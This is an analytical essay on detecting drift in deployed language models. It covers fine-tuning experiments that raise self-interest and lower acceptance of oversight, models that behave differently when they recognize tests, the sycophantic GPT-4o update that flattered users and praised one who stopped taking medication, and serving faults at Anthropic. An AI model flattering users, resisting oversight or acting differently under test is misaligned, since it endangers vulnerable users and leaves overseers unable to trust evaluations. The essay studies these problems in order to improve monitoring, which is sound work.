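Kaplan chose the two main traits after a preliminary run with 47 questions on seven traits. In that run, training Qwen entirely on harmful advice did not clearly change the overall share of aligned answers, which fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from a drop of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, though the second drop was borderline.

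The largest of seven noisy results tends to overstate the true effect, so Kaplan retested both traits with new questions. The drop on self-interest shrank to 12 points but was still clear, with an interval from 8 to 17. The drop on acceptance of oversight was clear only when Kaplan switched reasoning off.

Averaging over topics has the same effect. Li simulated a drop in quality that affected only the helpfulness of replies to creative requests. A monitor that pooled all six topics never detected it, while one that tested each topic separately did. With five quality criteria, separate testing means 30 tests instead of 5, and the alarm threshold must be six times as high to keep the overall false-alarm risk the same. The detection delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so the higher threshold lengthens it by less than half, which is worthwhile when a fault affects only one topic.

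### Drift that reasoning hides

The first section compared harmful medical answers with reasoning on and off at one dose. Kaplan's full series shows how the gap changes across doses. The table gives the percentage-point change in aligned answers relative to the same model trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
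| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Acceptance of oversight, Qwen without reasoning | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful, but the same weights showed steady drift with reasoning off. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activations along a direction associated with power-seeking. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the activations had moved 71% of the way to their final position, as had the self-interest answers given without reasoning. However, measuring activations requires access to the weights, and activations also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice shifted them about twice as far as adding harmful content then did.

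A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. When Kaplan allowed 256 tokens of reasoning at the 75% dose, the drop on self-interest shrank from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, 256 tokens of meaningless filler such as repeated dots reduced the drop from 23 points to 15, though this result is less certain. The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions, because misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. Reasoning may have hidden the drift because the training examples contained none, and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan did not test this explanation by training on examples with reasoning.

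*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning made several models less robust. For Qwen3-8B, its measure of alignment failure rose from 7.3% with no reasoning to 16.6% with 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Because reasoning can make a model look better or worse, an auditor should test with and without it. The choice of prompts can also hide drift. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, the side effects of harmful fine-tuning can remain but appear only when the prompt contains certain cues.

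### Which of a judge's errors cancel

Because a judge's constant bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison, Kaplan argues that an AI judge need not be more capable than the model it scores. This is mostly right, but other errors cancel only partly or not at all. Suppose a judge detects a fraction $s$ of the replies that have a trait and wrongly reports the trait in a fraction $f$ of the others. If the true rate is $\theta$, the reported rate is

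$$s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta),$$

and a true change of $\Delta$ appears as $(s-f)\,\Delta$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. If the true rate rises from 5% to 15%, this judge reports a rise from 33% to 39%. Both levels are badly wrong and the change looks smaller than it is, but its direction is right.

Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful and flagged no correct ones. If it was equally accurate on the tested model's answers, the true rate of harmful answers without reasoning at the 75% dose was about 55%, rather than the reported 42%.

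The errors do not cancel if the judge treats the two versions differently. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), the true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The judge recognizes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, so the reported share falls by a quarter of a point. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the error is systematic. An update can easily cause such a difference in the judge's treatment by changing the length or style of replies along with their content. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found comparisons that were accurate only because the judge happened to make errors of nearly the same size on both models.

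A null test can't reveal this problem because both of its rounds come from the same version. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends checking the judge on the comparison a study will report, which for drift means having people label replies from both versions. Kaplan checked the main classifier on 60 replies across all three tests, too few to detect a difference of a few points in how accurately it scored the two versions. Such a difference could matter for a drift of 3 points but could not explain one of 30.

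The judge can also change, since it is often a commercial model itself. To detect this, Li uses 200 replies that people have already scored. The current judge re-scores one of these 200 after every five new replies, and a second betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The replies and human scores are fixed, so only a change in the judge can shift this gap. If the second test raises an alarm before the main one, or within a set number of replies after it, the monitor attributes the drift to the judge.

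Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. A simulated harsher judge posed a greater risk, because its lower scores could be mistaken for a decline in the product. When Li used only 50 human-scored replies and re-scored one after every 20 new replies, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. If the judge and the product change together, the monitor attributes the change to the judge, so a real fault can go unreported until the operator recalibrates the judge.

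Periodic audits have a simpler solution. If the auditor keeps the text of the old replies, as Kaplan recommends, the current judge can score the old and new replies together, so an update to the judge affects both sets of scores.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is a harder problem, because a better judge doesn't help. Kaplan's prompts are easy to recognize as tests. Two AI judges gave them an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from one. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not drift less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring, but there is little variation to compare if nearly all the questions look like tests.

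Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable check either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type annotations to its Python code during evaluations but not in normal use. In some cases, the model added them without mentioning a test. The paper also cites evidence that recognizing a test can make safety-related behavior better or worse, depending on the model.

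If a model recognizes the test equally well before and after an update, the comparison is valid for behavior during tests but may miss drift in ordinary use. If the update makes the model better at recognizing tests, its scores can improve while its behavior toward users stays the same or gets worse. Kaplan suggests drawing prompts unpredictably from real use and adding internal readings, but does not test either defense against a model that deliberately hides drift. An outside customer can draw prompts this way but cannot take internal readings.

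Both kinds of audit also depend on choosing the right trait to score. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

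## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers against metrics

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI began replacing it with an updated version on Thursday, April 24, and had finished by Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. One user asked, as a joke, whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that are more worrying. When a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

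Complaints began at once. OpenAI watched the feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On May 2 it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a detailed account of the training and the checks before launch.

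### A reward from the thumbs buttons

OpenAI updates a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

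In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that the thumbs signal was probably too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts.

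### What each check found

Before a launch, OpenAI runs fixed evaluations and has experienced staff try the model by hand, a step it calls a "vibe check". It also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
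| A/B test | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some said that it felt "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the launch process |

The gap in the last row was avoidable. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

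OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluation and A/B test results because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic, because researchers with perhaps hundreds of measurements can easily come to believe that the measurements cover everything important.

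### Why more data would not have helped

The A/B test failed because it measured approval, which flattery raises. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the replies they rate, and a flattering update raises this to 84%. An operator has set up a CUSUM to detect a fall to 76%, in which each thumbs-up subtracts 0.05 from the total and each thumbs-down adds 0.18. Ratings contribute an average of −0.005 each before the update and −0.014 after it, so the update makes an alarm even less likely. A second CUSUM that looks for a rise would detect the change, but the operator would take the alarm as good news. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only make the operator more confident that the update was an improvement.

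The offline evaluations presumably contained few questions on which a flattering model would score differently from a frank one. When scores have nearly the same distribution before and after a change, the divergence in the delay formula is close to zero, and no realistic number of questions is enough to detect the change.

The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it appears, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings as one of the measures for judging it. A good rating could show that the training worked without showing that it rewarded the right thing. Choosing between candidates made this worse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI tested a handful of versions on users, and that the one staff called HH stood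 out. If users reward flattery, this procedure favors the most flattering candidate.

A longer test might not have helped either. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who had HH were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Companies usually treat daily return as a sign of lasting value, and here it favored the faulty version, as the ratings did.

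Users liked the update in the A/B test but complained as soon as it launched. One possible reason is that people who rate a reply see only their own conversation, where the praise may seem deserved. After the launch, they could compare replies online and see that ChatGPT praised everyone. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, so the average user may have still liked the new version. Lambert suggests it may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have measured the average correctly even though a small share of conversations became dangerous.

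A small amount of the right data would probably have been enough to detect the change. Suppose testers had described 100 bad business ideas to each version and counted how often it praised them. If the old version praised 20% and the new one 50%, the difference would be almost five standard errors.

### How much the testers' warning was worth

It is not certain what the testers warned about, so the episode doesn't show that the company should simply have trusted them. One episode also can't support the general claim that Lambert quotes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right.

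According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if this discussion never became part of the formal test results. The difference matters because engineers can test for a named fault before launch but can't do much with a report that a model feels "slightly off".

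The value of such a warning also depends on how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of those.

| Share of sound updates to which testers object | Chance that an update they object to is faulty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 60% | 13% |

In the last case, an objection barely changes the odds of a fault. A high rate of false alarms is plausible, because any update to a model's personality changes its tone, and people who know the old version well will notice. Having more testers or watching more features of the replies also raises the chance of a false alarm. Lambert thinks the testers were right this time, but he describes how hard it is to tell whether a model is odd or you have talked yourself into thinking so. If serious faults are rare, system neglect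 would add to the false alarms. Whether a 13% chance of a fault justifies a delay depends on how the harm from the fault compares with the harm from the delay.

The April example is also subject to selection bias. The warning became public because the launch failed, and a mistaken warning about a successful update would probably have stayed inside the company.

Testers may also have missed faults. The version that OpenAI restored, a late March update called GG, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. In March, he and other executives had received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored GG because going back further would have lost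 gains in mathematics, science and coding. Neither account covers the testers' view of GG. If they didn't object to it, they caught only one of two flattering updates. GG was also the natural baseline for judging HH, so comparing the two would have understated how sycophantic HH was.

### A record that could show whether testers are reliable

To find out, OpenAI would need each tester to write down, before seeing any metrics, how likely a candidate is to have a serious fault and what the fault would be. It would also have to define "serious fault" in advance and keep the predictions for every update, including the successful ones.

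This evidence would accumulate slowly from real launches. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if all five had been sound and testers had objected to none, the 95% upper limit on the testers' false-alarm rate would still be 45%. With 30 sound updates and no objections, it would be just under 10%. And when a company holds back an update, nobody learns how the public would have reacted to it.

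Blind trials would be faster. Testers could compare pairs of unlabeled versions. To measure false alarms, some pairs would contain the same model twice. To measure misses, other pairs would include a version with a fault that engineers had deliberately trained into it, as Kaplan did with harmful medical advice. The trials would also show whether testers can name the fault or only sense that something has changed.

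### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as those involving deception, reliability or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

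Outsiders can check little of this. In July, a Georgetown Law brief pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. It also asked who had approved the launch and what internal reports of sycophantic behavior existed. The commercial pressure remained in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, the kind of metric that had favored HH.

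OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides better evidence that the company now measures sycophancy. It reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but training on a score makes it less reliable as a monitor. If the grader misses some form of flattery, training can encourage that form while the score improves. An average over ordinary traffic can also hide failures in rare conversations. The ChatGPT version of GPT-5, as released in August 2025, still did badly in the troubled conversations that Kirgis and colleagues simulated.

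In a later case, one person's impression led to a measurement. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The level did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. The reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had favored replies that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest.

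The researcher's impression was useful because it concerned something colleagues could count. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblins, and employees who tested that model in Codex, its coding tool, noticed them immediately. The company added an instruction to suppress them. That was a sensible response to a harmless habit, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would block a profitable launch because testers felt uneasy.

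OpenAI has also begun to publish forecasts from an automated method and check them against results, a record that its testers lack. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have the candidate model write a new one. An AI grader counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new replies to forecast how common each will be after release. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the results used to check them. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has already used findings from the method in deployment decisions.

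Across three releases, the rate of prohibited content in a given category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Its forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were, on average across all 20 categories, no better than assuming that nothing would change.

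None of the 20 categories is sycophancy, but the closest is emotional reliance, in which the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. They also forecast a slight fall in replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs, but these rose from 3.5 to 5.2. The simulation would therefore have wrongly suggested that GPT-5.4 was slightly safer than the previous model on the kind of harm that the April update caused.

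## Claude in August and September 2025: faults hidden in a small share of traffic

Tests before a release examine the new model, but a fault in the serving software can appear at any time afterwards. In August and September 2025, three such faults worsened some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The company described them on September 17 in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and attributed the problems entirely to its infrastructure.

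Anthropic had dismissed this possibility in April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had become worse. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a statement Willison reproduced, that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same frozen file and running the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote. By August 2025 the servers were not identical, because Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each with its own optimizations. It was also offering Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

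### Three overlapping faults

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From August 5, some short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why the servers handled short requests badly. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

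The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code that Claude wrote might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault affected how the software picks the next token. The software first discards the tokens with the lowest probabilities, then picks at random from the rest. A large model runs on dozens of chips, so sorting the probabilities means comparing numbers held on different chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones.

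In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. At the lower precision, 0.3412 and 0.3415 round to the same number, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong results.

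This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
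| August 5 | The routing fault begins |
| Early August | Some users report worse answers |
| August 25–26 | Anthropic deploys the misconfiguration and the new token-picking code |
| August 28 | The corrupted output ends on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| August 29 | The load-balancing change spreads the routing fault, and complaints jump |
| Late August | Anthropic begins an investigation after complaints become more frequent and persistent |
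| August 31 | The routing fault reaches its worst hour |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration on Sonnet 4 |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and reverses the token-picking code on Haiku 3.5 |
| September 9 | Anthropic announces that it has found and fixed two faults |
| September 12 | Anthropic reverses the token-picking code on Opus 3 |
| September 16–18 | The routing fix reaches the last platforms |

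The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix, and for about three weeks of that time Anthropic did not formally investigate. Finding a fault on one model also did not end it on others. Willison (2025) noted in *9th September 2025* that Anthropic had already reported a serving problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The dates suggest that this was the corrupted output, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

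### Why the checks missed them

Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests. Engineers also tried the system by hand and released changes to a small "canary" group first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Suppose a corrupted token breaks the program in 10% of the tasks in a coding evaluation, but the model reads the error message and repairs nine out of ten of these programs. The share of tasks that end in a working program falls by only one percentage point, which is easily lost in the noise of a test with a few hundred tasks. A user watching the model work would see the error in about one task in ten and have to wait for the repair.

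Routing faults are also hard to catch because an evaluation run on a separate test server never passes through the load balancer that misroutes users' requests. Even if an evaluation had sent 1,000 questions through the live system in early August, only about eight would have been misrouted. If those eight had failed 30% of the time instead of 10%, the evaluation would have recorded fewer than two extra failures. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

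Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Users have good reason to want these limits, but they kept the engineers from examining many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Submitted conversations help with diagnosis but are a poor basis for estimating how common a fault is, because people mostly submit failures. A program that counts failed requests on each type of server could estimate this without any employee reading the conversations.

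The complaints also seemed to contradict one another. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect either platform. A customer who saw no change on Vertex AI and one who saw a sharp decline on Anthropic's own API were probably both right. Because the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates, the reports did not point to any single cause.

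Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. The faulty deployments of August 25 and 26 probably made the timing harder to interpret. A log that covered only changes to the model would not have helped, because the load-balancing change was to the system that distributes requests.

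### How dilution delays detection

Anthropic published the share of requests that the routing fault affected, but not how much worse the answers were. To see how a small share hides a fault, assume that 10% of normal requests fail and 30% of misrouted ones do. If the fault affects a share $\pi$ of traffic, the overall failure rate is

$$0.10 + 0.20\,\pi.$$

The overall rate rises from 10% to only 10.16% when 0.8% of traffic is affected, and to 13.2% when 16% is affected. If one false alarm is allowed per 100,000 scored requests, the CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of about 800,000 requests in the first case and 2,200 in the second.

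The first figure cannot be right for an actual monitor because it is longer than the average gap between false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm every 100,000 requests on average will raise one long before request 800,000. The closer approximation used earlier for refusal rates does not require false alarms to be very rare, and it gives about 41,000 requests.

This shorter delay is not much use. The monitor would raise an alarm about every 41,000 requests during the fault and every 100,000 requests without it, so a single alarm would be weak evidence of a fault. If the operator allowed only one false alarm per 10 million requests, detecting the fault would take about 280,000 scored requests, or more than nine months at 1,000 a day.

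The delay is so sensitive to the share of traffic because, for a small shift, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{(0.20\,\pi)^2}{2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}.$$

In the formula, the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the affected share of traffic, so halving that share makes the delay four times longer. Monitoring each type of server separately avoids this quadrupling. Among misrouted requests, the failure rate is 30% instead of 10%, and about 55 of them are enough to detect the difference. If the operator scores a random sample of all traffic, the delay is the time it takes for about 55 misrouted requests to appear in the sample.

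| Share of traffic affected | Delay by the formula, overall rate | Closer approximation, overall rate | Closer approximation, separate monitor for each server type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 800,000 scored requests | 41,000 | 7,000 |
| 16% | 2,200 scored requests | 1,000 | 350 |

An operator can do even better by sending test questions directly to every type of server, because detection then takes about 55 questions to the faulty type, however little traffic it receives. These figures assume that nearly all requests on the long-context servers are misrouted short ones. If many are genuine long requests, the monitor should also separate requests by length, or the long ones will dilute the fault again.

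Splitting the data this way doesn't add false alarms overall. Each request goes to only one monitor, so if every monitor raises one false alarm per 100,000 of its own requests, the whole system still raises one per 100,000. Splitting the same requests in several other ways as well, such as by region and chip, does add false alarms, but making each monitor's false alarms ten times rarer to compensate adds only about 15 requests to the detection delay.

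The main difficulty is choosing the right groups in advance. Grouping traffic by server type would have exposed the routing fault, and grouping it by chip would have helped with the corrupted output. The compiler bug would have been harder to isolate, because it depended on batch size and neighboring operations, which few operators would think to group by. A new group also has no history. If the long-context servers handled short requests badly from the start, the monitor would have had to compare them with the normal servers, because their own past would have shown no change.

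A more specific score can also counter dilution. Suppose unexpected Thai or Chinese characters normally appear in one English reply in 100,000, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first such reply has an average run length of 100,000 replies and detects the fault after 1,000 on average. The same fault raises the overall failure rate only from 10% to 10.09%, even if each corrupted reply counts as a failure.

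### Why affected users could notice first

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had far more misrouted messages than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic did not publish how many misrouted messages each of them had.

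If routing were completely sticky, all of an affected user's requests would go to the wrong server. In 20 requests, that user could expect six failures, compared with two for everyone else. The chance of at least six failures would be 58% for an affected user and 1.1% for an unaffected one. Without stickiness, every user's failure rate in early August would be 10.16% instead of 10%, and nobody could notice the difference from personal experience.

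But an outsider reading the complaints cannot tell which users are affected. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which 100,000 people each make 20 requests and complain if six or more fail.

| Share of users affected | Complaints from affected users | Complaints from unaffected users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| 0.8% | 467 | 1,116 | 1,583 |
| 16% | 9,338 | 945 | 10,283 |

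At 0.8%, complaints rise by about 40%, but most still come from people whose service has not changed. At 16%, they increase ninefold and most are correct. Real users don't count failures this carefully, but the pattern fits what happened. Anthropic found the early August reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and complaints jumped when the routing fault spread.

A 40% rise in complaints might not have stood out that summer, because the usual number was probably not steady. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the company also had capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August. Users already annoyed by these problems may have been quicker to complain about the answers.

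By late August, developers were sharing examples of broken or contradictory output on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the service or had secretly changed its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded that the postmortem had proved the users right. They were right that something was wrong, but not necessarily about each complaint or the suspected cause. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Before August 25, the only fault it identified affected less than 1% of requests to one model, so many early complaints may have been false alarms.

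It is also unclear whether faults caused all the complaints about Opus 4.1. On September 9, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), its series of public notices on the incident, that it was still looking into reports about that model. The postmortem lists no fault on Opus 4.1 after August 28. The later reports could have been mistaken or caused by a fault that Anthropic did not find.

Users' reports helped Anthropic diagnose the faults as well as detect them. Anthropic first saw the token-picking bug on Haiku 3.5, then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. It rolled back the code on Opus 3 eight days after the Haiku fix. In its September 9 notice, it thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. Engineers can look for a common cause when users report the model, the time and the symptom, but not when they report only that Claude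 has become worse.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replaced the approximate method of finding the most likely tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It promised evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, continuous evaluation on the live system, and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It asked users to keep reporting problems through the "/bug" command in Claude Code and the thumbs-down button in its apps.

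More sensitive evaluations could detect faults much sooner. In the dilution example, if the questions were sensitive enough that misrouted requests failed 60% of them instead of 30%, the formula's delay at 0.8% of traffic would fall to about a sixth of its length. Continuous evaluation on the live system directly addresses the routing problem, but a single average over all servers would still dilute a small fault. Tracking results separately for each type of server would shorten the delay in the example by a similar amount without new questions, but Anthropic did not say whether it would do this.

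The software engineer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ also quotes, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code against known correct answers. His criticism is persuasive for routing and token selection, where the correct result is known. A test can confirm that a short request goes to a normal server, or that the approximate method finds the same top token as an exact one. Such tests need no statistics and can run before a change reaches users. They would have caught the compiler bug only if they had included the batch sizes and surrounding operations that triggered it, so live monitoring would still have been necessary.

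When users complained again in 2026, Anthropic was more confident about its servers. It wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had immediately confirmed that its API and inference layer were unaffected. The faults that time were in the products built on them.

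## Claude Code in 2026: a daily benchmark, user complaints and three product changes

After Anthropic's postmortem on the 2025 faults, MarginLab, a group with no ties to the major AI developers, built a public tracker that tests Claude Code every day. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that made Claude Code worse. The tracker was running at the time and many users were complaining, so its results can be compared with their complaints.

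*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day and reports the share it completes over the latest day, week and month. The tracker also records running time, cost and the number of tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). The tasks come from Scale AI's benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab runs the latest release of the same program that customers use, so a fault in the model, the servers or the program itself can lower the score, and the score alone can't show which one is responsible.

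### What 50 tasks a day can detect

Suppose the pass rate is normally 58%. If the attempts are independent, 95% of results from $n$ attempts fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{n}}$$

of that rate. A larger difference counts as statistically significant.

| Period | Attempts | Significant difference | Drop the test detects four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.7 points | 20 points |
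| Week | 350 | 5.2 points | 7 points |
| Month (28 days) | 1,400 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

MarginLab's published thresholds for Opus 4.6 are similar, at 13.8, 4.8 and 2.3 points. The calculation assumes the normal rate is known exactly. If the baseline is one earlier month of results, the monthly threshold rises to 3.7 points, and a drop has to be about 5 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

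Reusing tasks also changes these figures. Suppose the same 50 tasks run every day, and Claude Code always solves 20 of them, never solves 12 and solves each of the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but only 18 tasks vary, so nearly all daily results fall within 8 points of the average. A threshold of 14 points is then larger than necessary. But even a precise monthly average covers only 50 different tasks.

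Repeated testing, by contrast, makes false alarms more likely. If the attempts are independent, a daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, and the weekly and monthly comparisons add more. In the example with 18 variable tasks, however, the daily test would raise a false alarm only about once in two years. The tracker's false-alarm rate therefore depends on how consistently Claude Code solves each task, which MarginLab could measure from its own records.

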